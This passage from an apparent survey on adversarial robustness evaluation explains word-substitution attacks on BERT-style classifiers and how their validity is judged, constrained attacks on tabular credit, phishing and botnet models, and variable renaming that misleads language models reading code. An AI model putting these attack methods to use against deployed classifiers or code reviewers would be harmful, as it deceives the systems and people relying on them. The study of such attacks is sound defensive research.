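where $p(i)$ is the share of altered texts with $i$ swaps and $p_{\text{val}}$ is the share of swaps that people accept. For TextFooler, this makes a text with one swap valid 24% of the time, a text with two swaps 5.8% and a text with three 1.4%. Averaged over the number of swaps, about 4% of TextFooler's successes came out valid, and about 1% of BAE's. This is the basis for their claim that 96% to 99% of the attacks do not preserve meaning.

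Multiplying the shares assumes that the swaps in a text are independent. Hauser and colleagues accept that this is untrue but expect it to make their estimate too high, partly because a reader may object to several changes together even if each is acceptable alone. But acceptable swaps may cluster in texts whose important words have close synonyms, which would make the estimate too low. In the extreme case, where a text's swaps are either all acceptable or all unacceptable, 24% of TextFooler's successes would be valid.

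Hauser and colleagues also offer evidence about why the attacks work. In news stories, the median word that TextFooler replaced had occurred 736 times in the training data, while the median substitute had occurred 18 times. Training BERT on texts with random substitutions, chosen without running any attack, cut TextFooler's success rate from 84.99% to 52.37%. A second defence makes eight randomly reworded copies of each incoming text and adds up BERT's scores for them. With both defences, the success rate fell to 3.93%. That figure probably understates how often an attack could succeed, since they applied the second defence only after TextFooler had finished altering the texts. They acknowledge that they did not test an attack that could query the whole system.

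Their case shows only that these algorithms seldom preserve meaning at every swap, not that valid attacks are rare. Morris and colleagues' results had raised the question of whether valid attacks are possible at all, which Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) tested in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*. They asked 43 crowd workers to fool RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, on 170 film reviews. The workers could swap only single words, saw the model's answer after each attempt, and were told to preserve meaning and grammar. Other people then rated the sentiment of the results and of the outputs of four automated attacks on the same reviews. The last column is the product of the two before it.

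| Attacker | Reviews that fooled the model | Successes that kept their sentiment | Reviews with a valid success |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.8% | 58% | 28% |
| Genetic attack | 38.2% | 86% | 33% |
| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | 35% |
| Particle swarm | 100% | 82% | 82% |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 92% |

The last column is approximate because Mozes and colleagues left out texts whose average rating was exactly neutral. Still, people found a valid attack on more than a quarter of the reviews, which is evidence against the idea that these models fail only on nonsense. The valid attacks people found took an average of 10.9 queries to the model, compared with 515 for TextFooler.

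People were not better attackers than the algorithms, though, and 42% of their successful attacks lost the original sentiment despite instructions to preserve it. Independent judges are therefore needed even when attackers intend to preserve meaning. The judges' sample should consist of successful attacks. Of the human attempts that failed to fool the model, 90% kept their sentiment, so including them would have made the successful ones look far more valid than they were.

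Hauser and colleagues' figure of 4% for TextFooler measures how often altered text keeps its meaning, while Mozes and colleagues' figure of 93% measures how often it keeps its label. In one of Mozes and colleagues' examples, a reviewer calls a film one of "the dullest movies" they have ever seen. TextFooler changed "dullest" to "neatest", which reversed the meaning of the sentence and made RoBERTa classify the review as positive. Judges still gave the whole review the most negative rating possible, presumably because the rest of it was just as scathing as before, so the label held even though the sentence's meaning had changed.

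Longer texts contain more such clues, which may be why BAE's outputs kept their sentiment 82% of the time in this study but got the original label only 55.4% of the time on Dyrmishi and colleagues' short reviews. The label is the right test for a classifier that gives an overall verdict, and by that test BERT and its relatives were not robust. Hauser and colleagues' stricter test makes more sense for a system that extracts individual statements, where reversing the meaning of one sentence would change the correct output.

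### Language models as judges

Human judges are slow and expensive, so recent benchmarks use language models instead. For the benchmark *DecisionRobust*, Lan, Liu and colleagues (October 2026) generated 10,093 altered texts from 1,332 questions, mostly by running character, word and sentence attacks against Jev, the decision model also tested in JevAdvBench. Two other language models, GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, then answered each altered question without seeing the correct answer. A success counted only if both still answered correctly.

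This check cut the combined success rate of the attacks on Jev from 69.7% to 36.6%. When Lan and colleagues gave the same texts to five other decision models, success rates ranged from 38.9% to 51.9% before the check and from 12.5% to 22.5% after it. They conclude that counting changed predictions alone can overstate how well an attack works. They cite AdvGLUE, a benchmark of altered texts that Wang and colleagues published in 2021, for its earlier warning that an apparent failure may come from an invalid edit.

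The effect of the check on Jev varied enormously by task.

| Task | Success before the check | Success after the check |
|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentiment | 93.9% | 73.5% |
| Choosing a relevant passage when negation matters | 98.0% | 20.4% |
| Predicting whether a market price will rise or fall | 85.9% | 19.7% |

The passage result is plausible, since adding or removing a "not" can easily change which passage is right. The market result is harder to interpret because nobody can reliably tell from a text which way a price will move, so the two judges would presumably get many of the original questions wrong too. As with people, their error rate on the originals should be the baseline. If each judge gets 90% of the originals right and their errors are independent, both are right on only 81%, and the check would reject about a fifth of valid texts.

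Model judges can label every successful attack instead of a sample, and fatigue doesn't affect their labels. Using two judges and hiding the correct answer from both makes it less likely that an invalid text passes because one model guessed the answer or was biased by seeing it.

The main argument against model judges is that they may share the target's weaknesses. An altered text built to fool Jev often fools other models, as the results above show, and it may fool the judges too. They would then reject a text that people would read correctly. This biases the results, because the edits that mislead the most models are the most likely to be excluded. Model judges also disagree with each other, as they did in JevAdvBench, and that comparison did not include people.

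Lan and colleagues used people as well as a model to check the smaller set of texts they selected for testing 30 models. GPT-5 first compared each altered text with its original and rejected changes to facts, quantities or conditions, even when the label stayed the same. People then made the final decision on every text edit. This left 141 altered texts. The set is useful for comparing models, but success rates on it do not estimate how often an attack works in general, because the selection favoured texts that had fooled several models.

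Before using model judges on a large scale, a tester can have people and models label the same few hundred texts, both altered and original. The tester can then measure how often the models accept an invalid text and how often they reject a valid one.

### Correcting the success rate

Once a tester knows what share of the successes is valid, the correction is a multiplication:

$$\text{corrected success rate} = \text{attack success rate}\times \text{valid share of successes}$$

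Herel and colleagues proposed a measure called the "real" attack success rate. Five annotators scored each altered text from 1 to 4 on how well it kept its meaning, and a text passed if its average score was at least 2.5. The researchers report that up to 70% of the adversarial examples in their tests should be discarded. A tester who cares about the label can use the same formula but ask annotators about the label instead of the meaning.

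Suppose an attack succeeds on 80% of the inputs that a model classified correctly. Judges review a random sample of the successes and find 55% of them valid, after adjusting for the errors they make on original inputs. The corrected success rate is $0.80\times0.55=44\%$.

Suppose a model has 90% clean accuracy, so it classifies 900 of 1,000 test inputs correctly, and an attack breaks 720 of those. Without correction, the measured robust accuracy is 18%. However, about 324 of the 720 altered texts are invalid. Counting only the other 396 as successful attacks gives a success rate of 44% (396 of 900) and a corrected robust accuracy of $0.90\times(1-0.44)$, or about 50%.

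The 50% is an upper limit on robustness to valid changes. The tester has good evidence that about 396 inputs are vulnerable, so at most about 504 of the 1,000 can be robust. The true number could be lower, because the 324 inputs with an invalid success could also be vulnerable to valid changes that the attack did not find.

Sample size matters too. If the judges looked at 100 successes, the valid share could plausibly be between about 45% and 65%. The corrected success rate would then be between 36% and 52%, and the limit on robust accuracy between about 43% and 58%. Labeling four times as many successes would halve the uncertainty.

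The 44% probably understates the model's vulnerability because PWWS, TextFooler and most similar attacks stop searching on an input as soon as the model gives a wrong answer. If that first success is invalid, the correction removes it, but the attack never searches for a valid one, which might have needed only a different synonym for the last word.

Suppose the attack had instead found three different successes for each of the 720 inputs. If each success had a 55% chance of being valid, independently of the others, at least one would be valid for $1-0.45^3$, or 91%, of these inputs. The corrected success rate would then be 73%, and robust accuracy would be at most about 25%. At the other extreme, validity might depend entirely on the input, so that a text with one invalid success has only invalid ones. More searching would then leave the rate at 44%. We can't tell which case is closer to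 the truth from labels for only the first success on each input.

A better test has the attack produce several successful texts per input and counts the input as vulnerable if any of them is valid. Lan and colleagues do this across attacks, counting a question as vulnerable if at least one successful text passes their check. The tester can also put the validity check inside the search, so that the attack discards invalid texts and keeps searching. Both methods give an imperfect judge more chances to accept an invalid text. If a judge wrongly accepts 10% of invalid texts and its errors are independent, an input with ten invalid successes has about a 65% chance of counting as vulnerable. A second, independent judge should therefore label the accepted text before it counts.

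## Attacking models of tabular data under constraints

Under the Lending Club instalment formula, a loan of \$10,000 over 36 months at 1% a month has an instalment of \$332.14. If an attack changes the term to 60 months, it must also change the instalment to \$222.44. An attack on text can try one word at a time and discard bad results, but a single change to a table with many linked columns will often break a rule. Attacks on tabular models therefore account for these rules during the search.

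### Penalties, projection and repair

Three operations keep a gradient attack on course as it takes steps that raise the model's loss.

Each rule in the constraint grammar has a penalty, a number that is zero when a record satisfies the rule and grows as the record moves further from satisfying it. For the instalment rule, the penalty can be the absolute difference between the recorded instalment and the correct one, here $332.14-222.44=109.70$. For a rule such as "open accounts do not exceed total accounts", it can be the size of the excess. The attack can use the gradients of these penalties to move back towards valid records.

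Projection enforces the limit on the size of the change. If a step takes the record further than $\epsilon$ from the original $x_0$, projection moves it straight back to that distance:

$$P(x)=x_0+\epsilon\,\frac{x-x_0}{\lVert x-x_0\rVert}$$

Projection can create an invalid record. Suppose the attack changes only the loan term, which the tester has coded as 0 for 36 months and 1 for 60, and the limit on the change is 0.5. Projection moves the term back to 0.5, or 48 months, which the lender does not offer.

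Repair recalculates any column that the other columns determine. Given a term of 60 months, it sets the instalment to exactly \$222.44, whereas a penalty only pushes the instalment in the right direction. But repair needs a rule of the form "this column equals that formula", so it cannot fix a term of 48 months. Repair can also push the record past the distance limit. Suppose the limit is 1 and the instalments, which span \$1,500, are scaled to run from 0 to 1. Changing the term uses up the whole limit, and repairing the instalment adds a move of $109.70/1500=0.073$. The total distance is $\sqrt{1^2+0.073^2}=1.003$, so the repaired record is valid but slightly over the limit.

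For this loan, repair imitates the lender's software, which works out the instalment after the applicant picks a term. *Tabular Bench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) similarly describes credit scoring as a setting where the applicant can alter some of the model's inputs and internal processing produces the others.

### From CPGD to CAA

CPGD, or Constrained Projected Gradient Descent, comes from the 2021 paper that defined the constraint grammar. It subtracts the penalties from the model's loss and tries to make the result as large as possible:

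$$\mathcal{L}(x)=\ell(h(x),y)-\sum_i \text{penalty}(x,\omega_i)$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss of the model $h$ on the correct label $y$, and each $\omega_i$ is a rule. The two parts can conflict, since the step that most increases the loss may also break a rule. The formula gives every penalty the same weight, so a penalty's influence depends on its units. A violation of 109.70 dollars would far outweigh a model loss of 1 or 2, but the same violation measured in thousands of dollars is only 0.11.

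CPGD also shrinks its steps on a fixed schedule. For step $k$ of $K$, the step size is

$$\eta^{(k)}=\epsilon\times 10^{-(1+\lfloor k/\lfloor K/7\rfloor\rfloor)}.$$

Simonetto and colleagues used ten steps in their 2024 study. With that number, $\lfloor 10/7\rfloor$ is 1, so each step is a tenth as long as the one before. If CPGD scales every gradient to length 1, as attacks that limit straight-line distance usually do, all ten steps together can take it only about 11% of the permitted distance from its starting point.

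MOEVA, the genetic search from the same 2021 paper, scores each candidate record on how wrong the model's prediction is, how far the record is from the original and how much it breaks the rules. In the 2024 study, the search ran for 100 generations on each loan. Each generation produced 100 new records, for a total of about 10,000, and 200 records survived to the next round. A 60-month record with the wrong instalment can survive because the model misclassifies it, and a later combination or mutation may give it a better instalment.

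CAPGD (Constrained Adaptive PGD) is the gradient attack that Simonetto and colleagues designed to replace CPGD. It keeps the penalised loss and changes the search:

1. Run the attack twice, once from the original record and once from a random point within the limit. The random start makes it less likely that the search gets stuck among invalid records.
2. Take a step along the gradient and project it, which gives a provisional record $z^{(k+1)}$. The first step size is $2\epsilon$, enough to cross the whole permitted region.
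3. Add momentum, which carries over part of the previous move, and project again:

$$x^{(k+1)}=P\big(x^{(k)}+0.75\,(z^{(k+1)}-x^{(k)})+0.25\,(x^{(k)}-x^{(k-1)})\big)$$

4. Repair the result.
5. At set checkpoints, halve the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. Also halve it if the best loss has not improved since then and the attack did not halve the step size last time.

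In a run of ten steps, the checkpoints come after steps 3, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. The gaps are so short that one unsuccessful step since the last checkpoint is enough to halve the step size.

Because repair comes after projection, CAPGD can return a record beyond the limit, as in the loan example. CAA (Constrained Adaptive Attack) runs CAPGD on every record, then runs MOEVA on those where CAPGD failed. Its final check counts an output as a success only if it satisfies every rule, lies within the limit and gets the wrong label from the model.

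### What the 2024 study tested

Simonetto and colleagues used four datasets with known constraints.

| Dataset | Critical class | Records | Columns | Domain constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| URL | Phishing addresses | 11,430 | 63 | 14 |
| LCLD | Unpaid Lending Club loans | 1,220,092 | 47 | 10 |
| WiDS | Intensive-care patients who died | 91,713 | 186 | 30 |
| CTU | Traffic from botnets (networks of hijacked computers) | 198,128 | 756 | 360 |

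They trained five kinds of neural network designed for tables on each dataset. TabTransformer and TabNet use attention, which language models also use. RLN learns how strongly to restrain each weight, STG learns which columns to leave out, and VIME trains partly on records without labels. Attacks could move a record by a straight-line (L2) distance of at most 0.5.

The attacks targeted only the critical class, because an attacker wants a phishing address to pass as legitimate, not the reverse. The percentages below are therefore shares of the critical class, not of all test records. The table shows selected measurements of robust accuracy under each attack.

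| Dataset | Model | Clean accuracy | CPGD | CAPGD | MOEVA | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| URL | TabTransformer | 93.6% | 91.9% | 10.9% | 18.2% | 8.9% |
| URL | STG | 93.3% | 93.3% | 72.6% | 58.2% | 58.0% |
| LCLD | VIME | 67.0% | 67.0% | 2.6% | 24.1% | 2.4% |
| LCLD | TabNet | 67.4% | 67.4% | 6.3% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| WiDS | TabNet | 79.7% | 76.0% | 10.2% | 13.9% | 5.3% |
| CTU | TabNet | 96.1% | 96.1% | 96.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
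| CTU | VIME | 95.1% | 95.1% | 95.1% | 40.8% | 40.8% |
| CTU | RLN | 97.8% | 97.8% | 97.8% | 94.0% | 94.0% |
| CTU | TabTransformer | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% |
| CTU | STG | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% |

The first row shows how misleading a weak attack can be. The URL TabTransformer looks almost perfectly robust under CPGD, but CAPGD breaks it on most phishing addresses under the same rules and limit. Across all the models, CAPGD broke 6,597 records that neither CPGD nor LowProFool, another gradient attack for tables, could break. It also broke every record that they did, 132 for CPGD and 3 for LowProFool.

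Simonetto and colleagues also removed CAPGD's components one at a time. Without the adaptive step size, the robust accuracy of the TabNet model for WiDS was 42.3% instead of 10.2%. Removing repair made a difference only on the loan data, where TabNet's robust accuracy rose from 6.3% to 30.4%. This fits what repair can do, since the loan data has formulas, such as the one for the instalment, whereas the URL rules are inequalities and if-then conditions, which repair cannot solve.

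Both halves of CAA are useful. In a comparison that also included BF\*, another search attack, CAPGD broke 477 records that the other two attacks did not, and MOEVA broke 953 that the others did not. Running CAPGD first also saves time because it leaves fewer records for MOEVA, which is slower. Against the RLN loan model, CAA took 10 seconds and MOEVA took 50. But on CTU, CAPGD breaks nothing, so running it first only adds to the total time.

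CAA did at least as well as every other attack on 19 of the 20 models. The exception was the STG loan model, where BF\* reduced robust accuracy to 53.0% and CAA to 53.6%.

### The botnet models

No gradient attack lowered the accuracy of any of the five CTU models, even when CAPGD ran for 100 steps instead of 10. A tester who used only gradient attacks would have reported robust accuracy above 95% for all five. But MOEVA caused TabNet to misclassify every botnet record it had originally classified correctly.

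The 360 constraints probably explain much of this. A gradient step usually changes many columns at once, and a single bad combination makes the record invalid. Repair can help only with rules that are formulas. A genetic search can change only the few columns that matter. BF\* also brought TabNet down to 13.0%, so more than one kind of search could find the weakness.

The figures for VIME and RLN turned out to depend on how long MOEVA ran.

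| CTU model | 50 generations | 100 | 200 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIME | 76.0% | 40.8% | 6.0% | 0.2% |
| RLN | 95.8% | 94.0% | 24.1% | 0.0% |
| TabTransformer | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.1% |
| STG | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% |

After 100 generations, RLN seems about as robust as TabTransformer and STG, but after 1,000 it has no robustness. TabTransformer and STG may be robust to these changes, or a different search might succeed against them.

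Results at larger limits give another reason for caution. Every record within a distance of 1 is also within a distance of 5, so raising the limit cannot raise true robust accuracy. Yet when Simonetto and colleagues raised the limit from 1 to 5, measured robust accuracy rose from 38.5% to 48.9% for the STG loan model and from 2.2% to 7.1% for the TabTransformer loan model. At the larger limit, the attack must have missed adversarial records that it could find at the smaller one. CAPGD's first step of $2\epsilon$ may be part of the reason, since it is ten units long at a limit of 5 and the attack has only ten steps in which to shrink it.

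### What attacking one class leaves out

Testing only the critical class makes sense for studying attackers, but it gives high scores to models that raise too many false alarms. A model that classifies every address as phishing has 100% accuracy on phishing addresses before and after any attack.

Simonetto and colleagues tested whether adversarial training, which adds attacked records to the training data, made the models more robust. It raised the URL TabNet model's accuracy under CAA from 11.0% to 91.8%, the best URL result in the study, and its clean accuracy on phishing addresses to 99.5%. However, the same model's accuracy over both classes is only 70.0%, as Simonetto and colleagues report in TabularBench. Half of the addresses in the dataset are legitimate, so the model must wrongly flag about 59% of them, which is more than most companies would accept.

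A more extreme case is a TabNet model for CTU, trained on attacked records and synthetic data. It has a robust accuracy of 100% because it labels nearly all traffic as botnet traffic, and its overall accuracy is 1.6%. Reports of robust accuracy for a single class therefore need to include the false alarm rate.

Adversarial training brought some real gains. It raised the TabTransformer loan model's accuracy under CAA from 7.9% to 70.3%. The model's accuracy over both classes was 59.0%, compared with 63.3% for the ordinary model, so more false alarms can account for only a small part of the improvement.

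### Why ignoring the constraints makes models look robust

TabularBench uses CAA to compare more than 200 models. The models use the same five architectures with different kinds of training, on the four datasets above and a fifth dataset, of malware. Simonetto and colleagues also attacked the models while ignoring the constraints, and concluded that doing so overstates robustness.

This seems backwards, because constraints remove records from the perturbation set. Let $S(x)$ contain every record within the distance limit and $S_\Omega(x)$ only the valid ones. Then

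$$S_\Omega(x)\subseteq S(x),\qquad\text{so}\qquad \text{true robust accuracy on }S\;\le\;\text{true robust accuracy on }S_\Omega.$$

Ignoring the constraints should therefore make a model look less robust. The published figures go the other way.

| Dataset and model | Clean accuracy | Attack ignores constraints | Attack follows constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| LCLD, RLN | 68.3% | 68.3% | 0.0% |
| CTU, TabNet | 96.1% | 96.1% | 0.0% |
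| URL, TabTransformer | 93.6% | 82.5% | 8.9% |
| URL, RLN | 94.4% | 90.1% | 10.8% |
| URL, VIME | 92.5% | 53.3% | 49.5% |

The difference comes from the scoring. In the middle column, the attack ignores the constraints while it searches, but the benchmark applies them when it counts successes. If an output breaks a rule, the benchmark puts the original record back and counts it as correctly classified. For example, if the attack fools the model by changing the loan's term to 60 months while leaving the instalment at \$332.14, the benchmark records a correct answer.

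Both columns therefore measure robustness to the same set of valid records, but only one uses an attack that accounts for the constraints. The score of the RLN loan model under the other attack would be 68.3% no matter how many loans that attack turned into invalid records that fooled the model. The comparison shows that an attack that ignores the constraints is a poor way to search for valid adversarial examples. Counting invalid outputs as successes could only have made the models look less robust to that attack.

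The choice of attack can also reverse the robustness ranking of two models. On URL, RLN scores 90.1% and VIME 53.3% under the attack that ignores constraints, but RLN scores 10.8% and VIME 49.5% under the attack that follows them.

Whether an invalid output should count as correct depends on the system around the model. Simonetto and colleagues assume a monitor that quarantines any record breaking a rule, so the attacker gains nothing from it. Without such a monitor, the impossible loan reaches the model and the wrong answer is a real failure. A tester should then remove the rule from the specification so that the attack can use records that break it. Reporting the number of invalid outputs is also useful, because a large number means that most of the search went into records that could not count as successful attacks.

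### Decision trees and foundation models

The figures so far are all for neural networks, but many organisations use ensembles of decision trees for tabular data. XGBoost, a widely used method of this kind, adds up the outputs of many small trees. Simonetto and colleagues did not attack XGBoost, but they compared it with their five networks by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random member of one class above a random member of the other. XGBoost beat the best network on four of the five datasets, by 0.001 to 0.013.

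CAPGD cannot attack a tree ensemble directly because the ensemble has no useful gradient, but a query-based attack can. *TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) describes several such attacks. One of them, ZOO, estimates the gradient by changing each column slightly and measuring the effect on the model's score. This works badly on trees because a small change seldom crosses a threshold. An attack on trees has to make larger changes, as MOEVA does when it mutates a value or copies one from another record.

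Boundary Attack needs only the model's labels. It starts with a large change that already fools the model, then shrinks the change while keeping the wrong answer. If the model has flagged an unpaid loan, for example, the attack could start from the record of a loan the model approves and move that record towards the unpaid loan's.

However, moving in a straight line between two valid records can break the rules. The midpoint between the 36-month and 60-month versions of the \$10,000 loan is a 48-month loan with an instalment of \$277.29. The lender doesn't offer that term, and the correct instalment for it would be \$263.34. Copying whole values from one record to the other and then repairing the instalment avoids both errors.

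An attacker who has the trees can read every threshold directly. All incomes between two neighbouring thresholds give the same output, so the attack needs to try only one permitted value from each interval, which also makes exact attacks on trees possible. An attacker with only query access has to find the thresholds by trial and error, which can take many queries.

TabPFN, the best-known tabular foundation model, is a transformer pretrained on a huge number of artificial tables. To assess a loan, it takes the new record and a set of labelled past loans, then predicts the new record's label in one pass, without further training. An attacker who has the model and the past loans can compute a gradient for the new record, so CAPGD should work in principle. MOEVA needs only query access.

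TabPFN's prediction depends on the labelled past loans as well as on the model. Its robust accuracy therefore applies only to the set of loans used in the test, and a lender that updates the set has to test again. None of the figures from CAA, TabularBench or TabAttackBench covers a model that works this way. TabTransformer and TabPFN both use attention, but that alone does not make TabTransformer's resistance on the botnet data evidence about TabPFN.

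### Measuring whether anyone would notice

A valid record can still look odd to a loan officer. He et al. use four measures of imperceptibility. Here $x$ is the original record, $x'$ is the altered one, and $s_i$ is the standard deviation of column $i$.

| Measure | Calculation | What raises it |
|---|---|---|
| Proximity | $\lVert x'-x\rVert$ | Large moves |
| Sparsity | Number of columns where $x'_i\neq x_i$ | Changes to many columns |
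| Deviation | $\sqrt{(x'-x)V^{-1}(x'-x)^T}$, with $V$ the covariance matrix of the data | Combinations of changes that are unusual in the data |
| Sensitivity | $\sum_i \lvert x'_i-x_i\rvert/s_i$ | Moves in columns that normally vary little |

On every measure, a lower number means a less noticeable change. Deviation, also called Mahalanobis distance, is the only one that accounts for how columns vary together. Suppose loan amount and instalment have a correlation of 0.9, and both have a standard deviation of 1 after scaling. Raising both by 1 and raising one while lowering the other by 1 are moves of the same length, 1.41, but the first has a deviation of 1.03 and the second 4.47. With two columns, the outlier threshold at the usual 5% level is 2.45, so only the second move counts as an outlier. Deviation can therefore detect some broken relationships that nobody has written down as rules,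 but only linear ones.

He et al. ran five attacks from image recognition on four models and 11 datasets. Three of the attacks (FGSM, BIM and PGD) limit how much any one column can change, while C&W and DeepFool look for an altered input that is close to the original in straight-line distance. The first three generally fooled the models more often, but their changes were easier to spot. On Adult, a dataset of census records, nearly all of their outputs were outliers, compared with 14–34% for C&W and 20–46% for DeepFool.

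An attack can also get low scores by changing nothing, since an unchanged record has a perfect score on all four measures. C&W sometimes did little better than random noise, and it changed no columns against logistic regression on two of the datasets. Averaging over only the successful attacks would make the comparison fairer.

Most of the attacks also changed few categorical features. Against neural networks on Adult and on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal records, FGSM, BIM, C&W and DeepFool changed 72–99% of the numeric columns but at most 1% of the one-hot columns. PGD changed about half of the one-hot columns. He and colleagues suggest that its projection step helps it move between categories, but its random start may be a simpler explanation, since random noise moves one-hot columns away from 0 and 1 whether or not this helps the attack. Such a shift may not change the category, for example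 if the "teacher" column only moves from 0 to 0.2.

These attacks do not enforce relationships between columns, so their success rates may include impossible records. The four measures can also rank changes differently than a person would. A loan officer might overlook small changes to ten columns but notice a single odd job title, even though changing only the job title scores better on sparsity.

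### What a distance of 0.5 means

Simonetto and colleagues chose straight-line distance partly because they consider it suitable for both numbers and categories. The changes that a distance limit allows depend on how the tester has scaled and coded the columns. In their 2024 paper, they set a limit of 0.5 without stating the scaling they used.

Two scalings are common. Min-max scaling, which He and colleagues used, makes each column run from 0 to 1. Standardization divides each column by its standard deviation. In an invented dataset, incomes run from \$0 to \$1,000,000 with a standard deviation of \$50,000, and ages run from 18 to 90 with a standard deviation of 12 years. Each type of housing has its own yes-or-no column, and 40% of applicants rent, 10% own outright and 50% have a mortgage.

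| Change | Distance, min-max | Distance, standardized |
|---|---|---|
| Income rises by \$10,000 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| Age rises by 5 years | 0.07 | 0.42 |
| Housing changes from "rent" to "own" | 1.41 | 3.91 |

With min-max scaling, a limit of 0.5 lets an attack add up to \$500,000 to an applicant's income or 36 years to their age. With standardization, the same limit allows \$25,000 or 6 years. Neither lets the attack change the applicant's housing. Under min-max scaling, a single very rich applicant can also change how much income an attack can add. If the highest income in the data were \$250,000 instead of \$1,000,000, the same limit would allow a rise of \$125,000.

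Standardization puts rare categories farther from the others. The standard deviation of a yes-or-no column is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the share of "yes", so it is small for a rare category, and dividing by it makes a change in that column count for more. Moving from "rent" to "mortgage" covers a distance of 2.86, while moving from "rent" to "own" covers 3.91, only because fewer people own outright. Replacing the three columns with a single code (0 for "rent", 0.5 for "own" and 1 for "mortgage") would bring a change from "rent" to "own" within the limit, but not one from "rent" to "mortgage". The order of the codes is arbitrary, but it would determine which changes the attack is allowed to make.

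The number of columns also affects how far an attack can move each one. A limit of 0.5 lets an attack move 25 columns by 0.1 each, but it can move the 24,222 columns of TabularBench's malware dataset by only 0.003 each when it changes them all equally. Many of these columns record whether a program imports a particular library. If these columns run from 0 to 1, adding a single import moves one of them by 1, which exceeds the limit. Simonetto and colleagues describe all the malware models as completely robust because CAA lowered their accuracy by no more than two percentage points. With that scaling, however, the limit would have prevented CAA from adding imports, one of the most obvious ways to disguise malware.

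Some attacks give each column its own weight. LowProFool measures how strongly each numeric column correlates with the label and makes changes to highly correlated columns count for more, on the assumption that people watch those columns most closely. An attack can also measure each change by its cost in money, which puts columns with different units, such as years and dollars, on one scale. A tester who keeps a plain distance limit can at least convert it back into original units before the attack starts, to see whether it allows changes that few lenders would call small, such as adding 36 years to an applicant's age.

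## Attacking programs and graphs without changing what they are

An attack on a loan record can directly edit the numbers the applicant supplied. Other models receive numbers that software has computed from something else. A phishing detector, for example, may receive the length of a web address and its number of slashes, but not the address itself. An attack can find a row of such numbers that the detector misclassifies and that satisfies every rule between columns, but someone still has to write a web address that produces that row. Attacks on classifiers that use counts and other measurements of programs have the same problem.

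### Feature space and problem space

*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) calls the real objects the problem space and the lists of numbers that represent them the feature space. A feature mapping $\varphi$ turns an object $z$ into its list of numbers $x=\varphi(z)$. A feature-space attack looks for a change $\delta$ such that the model gets $x+\delta$ wrong, while a problem-space attack looks for a series of edits $T$ to $z$ such that the model gets $\varphi(T(z))$ wrong.

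The mapping usually has no inverse, since many programs share the same counts and some combinations of counts match no program. For software, it usually has no gradient either. An attacker can edit the object and use the model's responses to guide further edits, or find a promising $\delta$ first and then search for edits that approximate it.

Pierazzi and colleagues ask anyone designing such an attack to specify four things:

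- Available transformations: the edits the attacker can make, such as adding code but not removing any.
- Preserved semantics: what must stay the same, such as the program's output on a set of tests.
- Plausibility: whether the result looks genuine to a person who inspects it.
- Robustness to preprocessing: whether the change survives automatic cleaning, such as the removal of code that never runs. For a cleaning step $A$, the requirement is $A(T(z))=T(z)$.

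Meeting these requirements often changes more features than the attacker intended. Suppose a model sorts student programs by topic using three counts: loops, calls to mathematical functions and import lines. One program has the counts $(2,0,0)$, and the attack wants one more mathematical call, so $\delta=(0,1,0)$. The call fails unless the program also imports the mathematics library, so the real result is $(2,1,1)$. The extra $(0,0,1)$ is a side-effect feature vector, $\eta$:

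$$\varphi(T(z))=x+\delta+\eta$$

Side effects can help or hurt the attack, and they differ between objects. For example, a program that already imports the library would have $\eta=(0,0,0)$. The recalculated loan instalment is a mild case because a formula predicts it, whereas side effects in software can rarely be calculated in advance.

Every real object that fools the model has a feature vector that fools it too. A problem-space attack therefore exists only if a feature-space attack does, and

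$$\text{true robust accuracy in feature space}\;\le\;\text{true robust accuracy in problem space},$$

as long as the feature rules permit every vector that a valid altered object could have. A certificate in feature space would then cover all the real objects as well. A successful attack in feature space proves much less, because there may be no object with those features. It carries over automatically only where the attacker can produce every permitted vector, as with the pixels of an image.

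### Renaming variables in source code

Renaming a variable consistently in source code provably preserves the program's behaviour. If a function computes `average = sum(scores) / len(scores)` and returns `average`, an attacker can change both occurrences of `average` to `maximum`. The function still returns the same number, but a hurried reader may think it returns the highest score. The experiments in *When Names Disappear* (2025) include a function named `compute_max` that adds numbers.

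The proof compares the two versions step by step as they run. For each version, the computer keeps a table of variables and their current values, and the two tables start out identical apart from one label. Each step reads and writes the same entries in both, so if the tables differ only in that label before a step, the same is true after it. This still holds at the end, so both versions return the same value.

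Renaming a variable preserves a program's behavior only if the new name is not already in use. For example, the statements `temp = a`, `a = b` and `b = temp` swap the values of `a` and `b`. Renaming `temp` to `a` turns them into `a = a`, `a = b` and `b = a`, which leaves both variables with the old value of `b`. The program also must not look up its own variables by name while running, as Python allows programs to do.

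Edits to a program's structure are harder to get right. In *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators* (2025), only 16 of 39 available transformations worked in the experiments, partly because of errors in edge cases. The study recommends that a shared collection of transformations include proofs of their correctness.

Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, compared how well language models and 50 computer science students from an earlier experiment predicted the output of 20 short functions. The table gives the share of correct answers.

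| | Original names | Meaningless names | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| All students | 40.46% | 38.68% | 38.02% |
| Beginners | 34.21% | 26.67% | 26.32% |
| Intermediate | 45.10% | 43.14% | 37.50% |
| Most experienced | 40.48% | 44.00% | 55.56% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.8% | 64.2% | 51.8% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 45.0% | 44.0% | 34.2% |

Misleading names hurt the less experienced students but made little difference on average. Le and colleagues think experts rely less on names, but with 50 students split into three groups, the experts' improvement may be due to chance. Both models in the table handled meaningless names well but lost 11 or 12 points with misleading ones, so the drop came from false information rather than from the loss of useful names. The other five models got fewer than a quarter of the answers right even with the original names.

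### An attack that changes one name

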